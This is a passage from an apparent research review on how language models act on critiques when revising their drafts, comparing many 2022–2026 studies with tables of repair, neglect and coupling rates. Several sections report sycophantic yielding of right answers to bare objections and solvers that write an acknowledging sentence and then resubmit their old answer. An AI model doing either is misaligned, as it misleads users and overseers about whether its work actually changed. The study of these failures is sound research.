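In an early test, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, gave GPT-3 models of several sizes a text containing offensive words and feedback naming the ones to remove. Only the models with 175 billion parameters made more than negligible use of the feedback, and a 2023 follow-up reported the same result. Deleting a named word takes no special knowledge, so the smaller models can't have failed for lack of it.

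### Exact feedback from a program

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ran a much larger test on 19 models, from the small open Qwen3 1.7B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The critic was a program that used fixed rules to report every requirement a draft still broke. The same rules decided whether the draft passed, so the feedback couldn't be wrong about what counted as success. Each model wrote its own first draft and could revise it up to eight times, with its earlier drafts and the feedback on them still in the conversation.

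The researchers used three families of task, with 480 cases in each:

- In the exact-length tasks, the text had to contain an exact number of words, between 10 and 500, and keep certain words or phrases. The feedback gave the current count, the target, the number of words to add or cut, and any missing phrase.
- In the lexical tasks, specified words had to appear in the text, in some cases at a particular position or at the end of a particular sentence.
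- In the compositional tasks, the text had to have a set number of sentences and either avoid certain words or keep every sentence within a length range.

The length targets came from human-written answers, and each of the other cases had a human-written text that met all its requirements, so all the targets were realistic.

Mean success across the three families ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. These averages combine the ability to pass on the first draft with the ability to repair a failed draft. On the compositional tasks, 98.5% of Claude Opus 5's first drafts passed, so few needed revision. The table below separates the two abilities for the other families, giving the percentage of cases that passed at the first draft and after eight revisions, and the share of failed first drafts that the model repaired, calculated from those rates.

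| Model | Exact length, first draft and final | Failures repaired | Lexical, first draft and final | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2%, 99.6% | 99.6% | 71.9%, 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3%, 99.0% | 98.9% | 52.9%, 98.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7%, 96.2% | 95.9% | 51.3%, 82.3% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3%, 88.1% | 87.8% | 16.0%, 42.9% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5%, 79.4% | 78.7% | 33.3%, 50.8% | 26.2% |
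| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8%, 70.1% | 69.9% | 44.8%, 54.8% | 18.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.8%, 68.5% | 67.3% | 46.7%, 58.8% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9%, 43.0% | 41.3% | 47.3%, 65.4% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3%, 15.6% | 13.6% | 28.3%, 43.3% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2%, 1.5% | 1.3% | 22.7%, 24.2% | 1.9% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash repaired 70% of its failures on length but only 18% on the lexical tasks. Its final lexical score was 54.8%, and most of those successes were first drafts that had passed before any feedback. A model can therefore respond well to one kind of feedback and poorly to another. Half of the lexical cases required particular words at particular positions within a fixed total length. Adding a word early in such a text moves every later word by one place, so fixing one requirement can easily break another.

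Even the two best models usually missed the requested length on the first revision, though they were given the exact number of words to add or cut. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 32.4% after one revision, 63.0% after two and 84.3% after three. Claude Opus 5's was 42.4% after one.

The study has no condition in which models revised without feedback, but the first-draft pass rates allow a rough estimate of how often repeated attempts would succeed by chance. If GPT-5.6 Sol had written nine independent drafts, each with a 5.2% chance of passing, at least one would have passed in about 38% of cases, far below the actual 99.6%. The same calculation for Qwen3 14B gives 19%, compared with an actual rate of 15.6%. This method overestimates chance success because some cases are harder than others, but it gives no sign that exact feedback helped Qwen3 14B more than writing new drafts from scratch would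 have.

The program's rules are also a low bar for quality, since they don't require a draft to keep every named entity, such as a person or place. In a later check on exact-length answers, about 27% of Qwen3.7 Plus's successful drafts had lost at least one, compared with about 3% of Llama 3.1 70B's.

### Requested change and actual change

With exact-length feedback, a tester can measure adherence in words. Let *W*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub>) be the number of words in draft *t* and *N* the target. The error, the requested change and the actual change are then

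*d*<sub>*t*</sub> = *W*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub>) − *N*,  *c* = −*d*<sub>*t*</sub>,  *a*<sub>*t*</sub> = *W*(*y*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) − *W*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub>),

and the error after the revision is *d*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *d*<sub>*t*</sub> + *a*<sub>*t*</sub>.

In an invented example, a draft has 130 words and the target is 110. The error is +20, so the requested change is −20. The reviser cuts 8 words, an actual change of −8, which leaves the draft at 122 words, still 12 too many. This is under-correction, because the reviser moved in the right direction but made only 40% of the requested change.

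Other responses to the same request would count as different mistakes. A reviser that swapped a few words but left the total at 130 would have taken zero action, as the researchers define it. One that cut 45 words would also have moved in the right direction, but its 85-word draft would be 25 words too short, a larger error than before.

Because models face different drafts and requests in an ordinary series of revisions, Jiang, Liu and colleagues used a fixed set of texts and varied only the target and the matching feedback, with requests to add or cut 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words. For each model they plotted a "response curve" of the median actual change against the requested change. A perfect reviser's curve would be the line *a* = *c*, where the two changes are equal. They drew curves for ten models from 24 texts and again from 48 different texts. The two curves agreed closely for every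 model (rank correlations above 0.85), so the errors come from the model rather than from a few unusual texts.

Two of the models came in both a base version, which was only pretrained, and a version that its developer had also trained to follow instructions. The table gives results for the 48 later texts. The columns overlap because an edit in the right direction can still overshoot and make the error larger.

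| Model | Right direction | Larger error | Zero action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 30.7% | 51.2% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 90.1% | 21.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 39.1% | 47.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, instruction-trained | 47.4% | 14.2% | 49.8% |

The instruction-trained Llama acted on the feedback far more often than its base version. The instruction-trained Qwen made fewer harmful edits than its base version but was more likely to leave the word count unchanged. The versions may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one part of the training.

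Larger Qwen models weren't consistently closer to the requested change in length. Qwen3 32B sometimes cut too much when told to shorten a text and added too little when told to lengthen it. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change was zero for every request from cutting 10 words to adding 20. The researchers turned off the reasoning mode of locally run models wherever the software allowed it, so some of these models might have done better if they could have counted words before revising.

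A good response curve didn't guarantee success either. Gemma 2 9B's median edits followed the exact line fairly closely in both directions, but the model succeeded in only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks. The median doesn't show how widely individual edits varied, and a draft that is one word off counts as a failure.

The curves were also only modestly useful for predicting edits in the full eight-revision runs. Predictions from each model's own curve were off by 15.5 words on average, compared with 17.5 for a single curve shared by all the models. For six of the nine models in this comparison, predicting no change in length would have been more accurate than the model's own curve. Some models edited so little in these runs that predicting no change worked well.

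How feedback is formatted and phrased can matter almost as much as its content. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 47.7% of the exact-length tasks when the conversation was in plain text, and in 79.0% when it was in the chat format the model was trained on. In a smaller test with 60 cases, Llama's success rate ranged from 65.0% to 83.3% across three phrasings of the same feedback. A developer whose reviser seems to ignore critiques should therefore check the formatting before concluding that the model is at fault.

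To look for signs that the models had registered the feedback, the researchers also trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity just before it began to write. For the instruction-trained Qwen3 8B, the classifier correctly identified whether the text was too long or too short in 88.0% of cases, although the model changed the length in the right direction less than half the time. As the researchers point out, this doesn't show that the model used the information when writing. But it does suggest that the problem arose after the model processed the feedback.

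### The same draft with different revisers

A weak reviser usually starts from its own weak drafts, which might be harder to repair. To separate the effect of the reviser from that of the draft, Jiang, Liu and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with three other models on 240 exact-length cases. Both models in each pair revised the same first drafts, some written by Llama and some by the other model, with the same targets and up to eight revisions. The table gives the percentage of cases that succeeded.

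| Other model | Llama's drafts, revised by Llama | Llama's drafts, revised by the other | Other's drafts, revised by Llama | Other's drafts, revised by the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 76.2% | 17.1% | 84.6% | 15.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.2% | 33.8% | 81.2% | 25.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 76.2% | 12.9% | 85.4% | 8.3% |

Llama led by 42.5 to 77.1 points, whichever model had written the draft. It seemed to do slightly better with other models' drafts than with its own, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable. The researchers chose exact-length tasks because the gaps between local models were clearest there, so the size of the lead isn't typical of revisers in general. The results do show that bad first drafts weren't the reason the other three models did worse.

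The result also complicates Kim and colleagues' finding that larger revisers gained more from identical critiques. Llama 3.1 8B is smaller than all three models it is compared with here, yet its mean success across the three families (75.8%) was well above that of Qwen3 32B (56.0%). Size may predict improvement within one family of models and one kind of task, but not across developers.

### Returning to earlier drafts

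Models that failed often resubmitted a draft that the program had already rejected. Jiang, Liu and colleagues counted only character-for-character repetitions, and found them in 84.8% of failed runs in the exact-length tasks, 78.7% in the lexical tasks and 90.2% in the compositional tasks. The most common ending was three identical drafts in a row, which occurred in about half of the failed runs in the exact-length and lexical tasks and 71.2% in the compositional tasks. In other runs, the model cycled through two, three or four drafts. Yen and colleagues' *Seq@K* found that Qwen3 Coder Flash also often resubmitted rejected code.

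The way the researchers ran the local models doesn't explain the failures, though it may account for some of the repetition. The models always chose the most probable next piece of text, which makes repetition more likely than random sampling does. When the researchers switched to random sampling for three models on 60 cases, average success changed by no more than about five points and the ranking stayed the same.

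Runs with more repetition were less likely to succeed later. The researchers compared exact-length runs that had still not succeeded after four revisions, adjusting for the model, the size of the current error and several other factors. The estimated odds of later success for a run made up entirely of repeats were about 5% of those for a run without any. This is an association, and the model may repeat itself more in cases it couldn't solve anyway.

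To test whether the earlier conversation kept models stuck, the researchers restarted some runs in which models had been repeating themselves, keeping only the latest draft and its feedback. On exact-length tasks, this raised the chance that the next revision would be new by 42.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49.2 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM. On tasks that fixed the last word of each sentence, removing the history made Falcon-H1 7B 60.6 percentage points less likely to escape the repetition. Clearing the conversation is therefore unreliable, and it may discard details that the reviser needs, as Yen and colleagues' results with summarised attempts also suggest.

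More attempts also fixed few of the failures. The researchers continued 144 selected failed runs for up to 32 revisions, and 12 succeeded. Llama accounted for 10 of those 12, from its 24 runs. Most of the other models in this check were already performing about as well as they ever would.

### Feedback from a critic with the answers

Counting words is an unusual skill, and a model that uses feedback badly there might use it well on questions of fact or reasoning. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on such questions. The tasks included competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA), trivia, general knowledge across many subjects, and multiplication of five-digit numbers. The revisers included Llama 3.3, two Llama 4 models, and Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking, in which it reasons at length before answering.

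A reviser attempted a question, a critic with access to near-complete correct answers wrote feedback, and the reviser tried again, for up to ten rounds. In tests with the three Llama models, the researchers compared three kinds of feedback. The first indicated only whether the answer was right. In the second, the reviser itself explained the error, and in the third, a stronger model did. Accuracy rose with the quality of the feedback, which is good evidence that these revisers depended on its content.

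All the models nevertheless levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using the feedback fully, a shortfall the researchers call feedback friction. To find the cause, they had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the questions that Claude 3.7 still got wrong after ten rounds. It attributed all the remaining errors on GPQA and AIME to the reviser, along with 72.4% of those on trivia and 64.6% of those on MMLU Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge. Two people labelled a random sample of 50 errors per task, and o4-mini agreed with them 96% of the time.

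o4-mini attributed most of the rest to the feedback, which accounted for 28.0% of the remaining errors on MMLU Pro and 25.0% on trivia. A critic with the right answer can still misidentify the reviser's mistake or explain it badly. The feedback in this study is therefore less certain to be correct than a program's word count, and the reviser isn't responsible for the whole shortfall. The label for the reviser's share, "feedback resistance", covers any failure to incorporate good feedback, whether the reviser ignored it or tried to follow it and couldn't.

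#### Two sampling remedies

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tried to make the revisers less likely to keep their wrong answers. They first raised the temperature by 0.15 each round, which makes a model's choice of words more random. The two Llama 4 models then gave more varied answers, but these were rarely better.

The second remedy added a filter. In each round, the model generated 25 answers, and the researchers removed any it had already tried, which they knew were wrong. They picked one of the remaining answers at random. If none remained, they picked one of the original 25. This worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the target on every dataset. On AIME 2024, neither Llama 4 model got much beyond 75%.

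The gains from the filter are weak evidence of better use of feedback, especially on multiple-choice questions. GPQA offers four options, so a model that never repeats an answer must reach the right one by the fourth attempt, whatever the feedback contains. Accuracy on GPQA still fell short of 100%, which suggests that in some rounds all 25 answers repeated earlier attempts. The filter also helped on questions without options, where ruling out wrong answers helps much less.

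#### Saying yes to the feedback

The researchers also asked the revisers whether they understood the feedback (more than 95% of answers were yes) and whether they would update their beliefs about the problem (more than 96%). The same models then failed to apply the feedback in later attempts.

A model can answer "yes" to such questions because agreeing is polite, so the high rates aren't good evidence that it understood. The rates are useful as a warning about revisers that acknowledge a critique before rewriting, because an opening line that accepts every point is almost no evidence of whether the text below it has changed.

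#### Confidence and resistance

An early version of *Feedback Friction* listed overconfidence among the causes that the researchers had ruled out. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, reports the opposite, that a model's confidence on a question predicts its resistance to feedback. The later analysis measured confidence by semantic entropy, which depends on how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers repeatedly. The researchers sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same final answer, and calculated

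*H* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *P*(*C*<sub>*i*</sub>) log *P*(*C*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *P*(*C*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the estimated probability of group *i*. If all 50 answers agree, *H* is 0 and the model counts as fully confident. If they split evenly between two answers, *H* is about 0.69.

They compared this with the share of initial failures that the model repaired, the measure used in the table of exact-feedback results above. For Llama 3.3 and one of the Llama 4 models, the share rose from near zero on the most confident answers to between 0.4 and 0.8 on the least confident.

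The published finding is the one to use, but with some caution, because the 50 answers were sampled after the model had seen its previous answer and the feedback. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times at that point is already resisting the feedback, so low entropy partly measures the resistance it is supposed to predict. Measuring entropy before any feedback would better test whether confidence precedes resistance.

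Other explanations for why models resist correct feedback had less support. Neither the familiarity of a question's subject nor the number of reasoning steps it required made a consistent difference. Different models also resisted feedback on largely different questions. That fits the fixed-draft results, where the outcome depended heavily on which model was revising.

### Where the problem persists in 2026

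*RefineBench* shows that revisers do much better when they are told what is wrong with their answers. It has 1,002 problems in 11 domains, each with a checklist for grading answers. In guided refinement, the reviser receives feedback on the checklist items its answer failed. In self-refinement, it has to find the flaws itself. Performance fell with each of the five rounds of self-refinement. With guidance, proprietary models and open models with more than 70 billion parameters brought their answers close to perfect within five rounds.

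The main obstacle for such models, then, was a lack of critiques that correctly identified the flaw. Open models below 70 billion parameters also persistently failed to use feedback, even when it specified which parts were wrong.

Neither the threshold of 70 billion parameters nor the 175 billion of the word-removal test should be treated as a general rule. In the exact-feedback tests, Llama 3.1 8B did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the lexical tasks, and its mean success matched or beat that of four of the seven models that the researchers used through online services. But most small open models did badly in these tests. The researchers ran 12 models locally, all with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and ten of them succeeded on fewer than half of the cases on average.

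Many studies of critique and revision, including *Constitution or Collapse?* and Bell and colleagues' work, use models of those sizes. A null result for critiques at that scale may reflect the reviser's limits more than the value of critiques. But removing harmful advice is easier than hitting an exact word count, so poor scores on word counts don't mean that these models can't follow a critique about harm.

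Among newer models, the weakness depends on the task. It almost disappears in GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 when a program can check every requirement and the reviser gets several attempts. Gemini 3.6 Flash still leaves more than a third of its lexical failures unfixed, and GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus leave about two-thirds or more.

On reasoning questions, the strongest reviser named in *Feedback Friction* is Claude 3.7, which is several generations old, so the paper's results are no longer a fair estimate for the best models. Better evidence of a remaining problem comes from long answers judged on many criteria. Yen and colleagues gave newer revisers critiques written with access to the marking rubric, and the revisions still left about a quarter of the failed criteria unmet.

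## Ignoring a critique, failing to carry it out, and being right to reject it

A revision can depart from a critique in three ways. The reviser may leave a wrong answer unchanged, replace it with another wrong answer, or keep a correct answer because the critique is mistaken. A simple adherence score counts all three against the reviser, even though the reviser is right to keep a correct answer. An unchanged answer looks the same in a transcript whether the reviser ignored a sound critique or rejected a mistaken one, so a tester has to know whether the original answer was correct.

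When the original answer is wrong and the critique is useful, the chance of repair is

*P*(repair) = *P*(change) × *P*(correct | change),

where *P*(change) is the chance that the reviser changes the answer after the critique, and *P*(correct | change) is the chance that a changed answer is right.

In an invented example, two revisers receive sound critiques of the same 100 wrong answers. Reviser A changes 25 answers and gets 20 of them right, while reviser B changes 80 and also gets 20 right. Both have a repair rate of 20%. Reviser A would gain most from a prompt that makes critiques harder to skip. Reviser B already acts on most critiques, so it needs more detailed ones or more skill at the task. Now suppose both receive mistaken critiques of 100 right answers, and A changes 5 of them while B changes 60. B has then spoiled three times as many answers as it repaired, but its repair rate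 doesn't include the spoiled answers.

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) applies a similar split to five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on mathematics and science questions. The revisers saw either answers from other copies of the same model or only their own earlier answer, with no separate critic. When copies debated, they changed 1.3% to 21.0% of answers, depending on the model and the test. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong.

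That range sounds worse than it is, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated competition problems, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%.

### Useful critiques that changed nothing

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of passing critiques to a solver on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. Every role used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The critics didn't have the correct answers, but an evaluator did. After a failed submission, the evaluator could return a hint, and the models could try again.

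In the first arrangement, a pipeline, one copy of the model plans, another solves the problem, and a third reviews the solution and either approves it or returns it with a critique. The critique appears in a separate advice field of the solver's prompt. In the second arrangement, a group discussion, three copies work on one shared answer, and all three must approve it before submission.

| Measure | Pipeline | Group discussion |
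|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Objections that concerned a wrong answer | 0.861 | 0.644 |
| Coupling rate | 0.336 | 0.935 |
| Reviewer-guided repair | 0.051 | 0.286 |
| Right answers that survived a false objection | 92% | 71% |

The coupling rate is the share of useful critiques after which the very next answer differs from the criticised one:

coupling rate = (useful critiques followed by a changed answer) / (all useful critiques).

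In the pipeline, the answer changed after 1,766 of 5,253 useful critiques, and in the group discussion after 4,876 of 5,214. A critique counts as useful if it calls for revising a wrong answer, even if it misidentifies the error. The coupling rate includes changes that the critique didn't call for, so it is a looser measure than adherence. It also doesn't establish that the critique caused the change.

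Reviewer-guided repair is the share of wrong answers that became right after the critic had objected to them. Dividing it by the coupling rate gives a value for *P*(correct | change) of about 0.15 in the pipeline and 0.31 in the group discussion, though these figures are rough because the two rates count cases differently. The group changed criticised answers almost three times as often as the pipeline did, and its changes were right about twice as often. Most of the gap in repair comes from how often answers changed, and the rest comes from how often the changes were right.

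Yang and colleagues also traced what became of every wrong first answer during review.

| Outcome for a wrong first answer | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 11.0% | 25.7% |
| Changed but still wrong | 40.2% | 48.1% |
| Unchanged | 48.8% | 26.2% |

They call the last outcome neglect, and it was the pipeline's most common failure. The name fits only some of these cases, because the formula counts every wrong answer that stayed the same, even when the reviewer had approved it and so gave the solver no critique to act on. The pipeline's reviewer missed about a quarter of wrong answers.

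The researchers caution that part of the difference in uptake comes from each protocol's rules for updating and submitting answers. In one pipeline run, the reviewer wrote out a corrected answer, but the pipeline still submitted the old one. In the group discussion, a copy that objects can also propose a replacement, so the critic and the reviser may be the same copy. The coupling rate therefore describes the whole arrangement of models and rules more than how gpt-oss-120b responds to a critique it has read.

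#### What the extra uptake cost

The group discussion also acted on false critiques more often. There were about 16 false critiques for every 100 useful ones in the pipeline and about 55 in the group discussion. At the rates in the first table, this means the pipeline repaired about 5 answers and spoiled about 1 for every 100 useful critiques, while the group discussion repaired about 29 and spoiled about 16.

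More than half of the group's repairs were therefore cancelled out. Review raised the share of reviewed answers that were correct by 5.8 percentage points in the pipeline and 6.7 in the group discussion, a small difference given how far apart the coupling rates are. Much of the group's lead in final accuracy probably came from something else, such as better answers before review.

A smaller run with Gemma 3 27B, on 835 of the problems, gave a similar result. Coupling was much lower in the pipeline than in the group discussion (0.092 against 0.742), but the pipeline solved more problems (65.6% against 58.7%), so high uptake isn't enough to make an arrangement better.

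#### Two attempts to increase uptake

Yang and colleagues tried to make the pipeline's solver use the critiques more. One version required it to begin with a sentence acknowledging what the reviewer had noted. In that version, neglect rose from 48.8% to 79.2%, the coupling rate fell to 0.2 or less, and final accuracy dropped from 85.2% to 82.5%. The solver could satisfy the instruction by writing the sentence and then repeating its old answer. As in *Feedback Friction*, the researchers could learn almost nothing about the revision from a statement of agreement.

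The other version moved the critique from its separate field into the solver's main working context. Final accuracy rose slightly, to 86.3%, but neglect was higher (69.8%) and the coupling rate was lower (about 0.25 at most) than in the original pipeline. Yang and colleagues interpret the accuracy gain as a sign that more direct presentation improves uptake, and this version did do better than the one with the acknowledgement. But because neglect and coupling were both worse than in the original pipeline, the gain must have another explanation. The researchers suggest that some problems were solved before they reached a useful critique.

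### Noticing an error and fixing it

Without a critique, a reviser must notice the error as well as fix it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same two-step task to find where revision goes wrong. Each first answered a question, then saw an earlier answer with a short explanation and could keep or change that answer. The people were non-expert crowdworkers. The main tests used five models, all now old: Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

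On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the crowdworkers' average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%. No model's accuracy changed by more than 1.4 percentage points, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet started at almost the same level as the crowdworkers. On a second task, guessing the 1-to-10 score that accompanied a film review, the crowdworkers' error fell by 17.8%, while every model's error rose, by between 5.1% and 29.2%. This second comparison somewhat overstates the crowdworkers' advantage, since they began with larger errors than the models and finished at about the same level.

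The prompt also asked revisers to agree or disagree with an annotator's answer, which may have encouraged needless changes. When Tao and colleagues asked models to revise a film score only after identifying a specific error, the models changed fewer scores and did less harm, though they still did some. The pattern also appears in a newer model, GPT-5.2, whose accuracy on the mathematics questions fell from 84.2% to 83.1% after revision.

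The results for the two tasks suggest different weaknesses. On the mathematics questions, models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect errors. For the film scores, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6, so they could barely identify which scores needed changing.

Tao and colleagues then told each model whether its answer to a mathematics question was right, so it no longer had to notice errors itself. They did not give it the correct option or any explanation. A model that discarded its rejected answer and guessed among the other three options would be right 33.3% of the time.

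| Model | Wrong answers repaired when told they were wrong |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Mistral Large | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8% |

Only DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired answers more often than guessing would. GPT-4o matched guessing, and the other two models did about half as well. Those two may have often kept the answer just identified as wrong, or they may have favored another wrong option. The repair rate can't distinguish between ignoring a critique and failing to carry it out.

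All five models kept at least 97% of their right answers when told they were right. For Mistral Large and Llama, much of the benefit of the extra information came from avoiding needless changes rather than from fixing wrong answers. The weak step therefore depends on both the task and the model, so one remedy won't suit every reviser.

### Whether models defend their own drafts

A reviser might also leave a flaw alone because it wrote the flawed text. Models often favour their own writing when judging, which could make them reluctant to accept corrections. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using corrections that a program had verified.

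The researchers used drafts that broke a checkable instruction, such as writing in capitals or including a certain word. For each draft, they kept one small edit that a program found to fix the problem without breaking any other checkable instruction. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the original conversation, and a model from a different family made the same decision in a new conversation. The researchers told neither model that a program had verified the edit. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B.

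Across 85 drafts, authors rejected 15.3% of the verified fixes and the other models rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). Authors therefore showed no sign of being more reluctant, but Guey and Bougault warn that the study was too small to exclude effects below about 13 points. The comparison also depended on how strict the other model was. Rejection rates ranged from 13.7% to 17.5% for the four authors and from 8.8% to 43.6% for the models compared with them.

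In 38 of 39 rejections, the author cited a flaw in the edit rather than a preference for its own version. One edit added a required name to a limerick but, according to the author, broke the rhyme scheme. The program checked only the formal instructions, so an edit could pass and still make the text worse. A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but at least some of these rejections could have been sensible.

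### Confident false critiques

In mathematics, it is easier to show that a rejection was right. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers, and it got 52 right. Gemini itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B then each critiqued the same solutions without access to the correct answers. If a critic rejected a solution, Gemini revised it once using the critique.

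Llama rejected only two solutions, and Gemini didn't change the answer to either. Llama also approved an answer of 6, with fluent praise for the calculation, when the correct answer was 133. The table counts what happened after the other critics' rejections.

| Outcome | Self-critique | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer repaired | 9 | 12 |
| Wrong answer changed, still wrong | 23 | 12 |
| Wrong answer unchanged | 9 | 3 |
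| Right answer spoiled | 3 | 0 |
| Right answer kept | 15 | 1 |
| Total | 59 | 28 |

After critiquing its own wrong answers, Gemini changed 32 of 41 and got 9 of those 32 right, so the repair formula gives a chance of repair of 0.78 × 0.28 = 0.22. With gpt-oss-20b's critiques, the chance was 0.89 × 0.50 = 0.44. The comparison between critics isn't entirely fair, because gpt-oss-20b objected to fewer wrong answers, and those may have been easier to fix.

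The larger difference was in false critiques. Gemini rejected 18 of its own 52 right answers, and gpt-oss-20b rejected only one. Some of Gemini's false critiques were specific and sounded expert. On one problem, Gemini had found the correct answer, 17, but then objected that the 17 sets of three points wouldn't always give 17 distinct circles, citing a theorem about triangles. It changed the answer to 7, and a tester who scored adherence alone would have given that revision full marks. In another critique, about placing bishops on a chessboard, it asserted a formula without justification and got 42 instead of the correct 38.

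Tanveer cut the solutions to their last 2,000 characters before review. Some critiques may have been false because the critic lacked the earlier steps, and a self-critique of the full solution might be more accurate.

Gemini left its answer unchanged after 15 of the 18 false critiques, and the three answers it changed all became wrong. If it had followed all 18, its final accuracy would have been about 43%, below the 52% it reached with no review. It finished with 58%, but that gain over no review wasn't statistically significant. With gpt-oss-20b as critic, it reached 64%, which was a significant gain.

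Tanveer attributes the survival of the 15 right answers to "revision inertia", a general tendency to leave answers alone. But Gemini changed 78% of the wrong answers it had criticised and only 17% of the right ones, which suggests a more selective process. It may have recognised which critiques were false, or it may simply have solved each problem again, reaching the same result where its method was sound and a different one where it wasn't. The study didn't include direct revisions of the same answers, which would help to separate these explanations.

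### Giving way without a reason

Some feedback only expresses doubt about the answer and gives no argument to judge. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* describes such a case.

In that 2026 paper, the researchers had a model answer chemistry questions, then told it that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned between 22% and 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. The researchers conclude that it treated negative feedback as an instruction to change the answer, not as evidence about whether the answer was right.

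*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) names two kinds of change that a tester needs to separate. Unsupported yielding is giving up a right answer when a user objects without offering new information. Rational updating is correcting a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. Its central warning is that training a model not to yield can also make it worse at updating.

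In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a similar distinction into training. Their models answered multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and earth science, then received a stock comment that opposed the answer, supported it or asked the model to check it. The comments contained no information about the question. The reward depended on whether the answer was right before and after the comment.

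| First answer | Second answer | Name in the paper | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |

A reward based only on the final answer would not distinguish correction from robustness, or a spoiled answer from one that was wrong throughout. The next table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B as percentages of all questions, averaged over the three subjects.

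| Version | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.78 | 2.68 | +0.11 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.89 | 3.72 | +0.17 |
| Reward for the change, with all weights | 8.11 | 1.68 | +6.43 |
| The same, plus a final answer-selection step | 13.54 | 4.58 | +8.97 |

Rewarding only the final answer increased the number of wrong answers corrected and the number of right answers made wrong by about the same amount, so the two increases cancelled out. Rewarding the change itself tripled the corrections and reduced the number of right answers made wrong. The full system, in which another model of the same size reads the candidate answers and chooses one, had the largest net gain but made more right answers wrong than the untrained model did. A user who cares most about keeping right answers might prefer the version without the second model.

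The comments in this study carried no information, so the corrections came from the model reconsidering the question. *ReCrit* therefore shows that training can make a model more selective about changing its answers, but it doesn't test whether the model can follow a detailed critique. Qwen3-Max, a much larger model from the same family, also changed correct answers to wrong ones. It did so on 6.98% of all the biology questions, or about one in seven of those it had first answered correctly.

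A model is harder to mislead or correct when it can see its earlier reasoning. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model received notes that named an answer, sometimes with an argument. Notes that named the right answer without an argument corrected 80.2% of wrong answers when the model couldn't see its earlier reasoning, and 23.3% when it could. This table covers the cases where the model could see its earlier reasoning.

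| Note | Wrong answers corrected by a true note | Right answers spoiled by a false note |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 23.3% | 1.9% |
| Answer with an argument | 71.4% | 20.5% |

The model accepted both sound and mistaken notes more often when they came with an argument, though it still accepted true arguments far more often than false ones. A critic that explains its critiques will therefore get more of both kinds accepted. Similarly, the resistance that *Feedback Friction* found in confident models preserves both right and wrong answers.

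Agreement among several sources can overcome this resistance. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models saw answers from peers. When all the peers were wrong, models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, compared with 15.6% when the peers disagreed among themselves. When all the peers were right, models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7%. Models were easier to mislead than to correct, perhaps partly because the questions that a model first gets wrong tend to be harder.

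### When following critiques pays off

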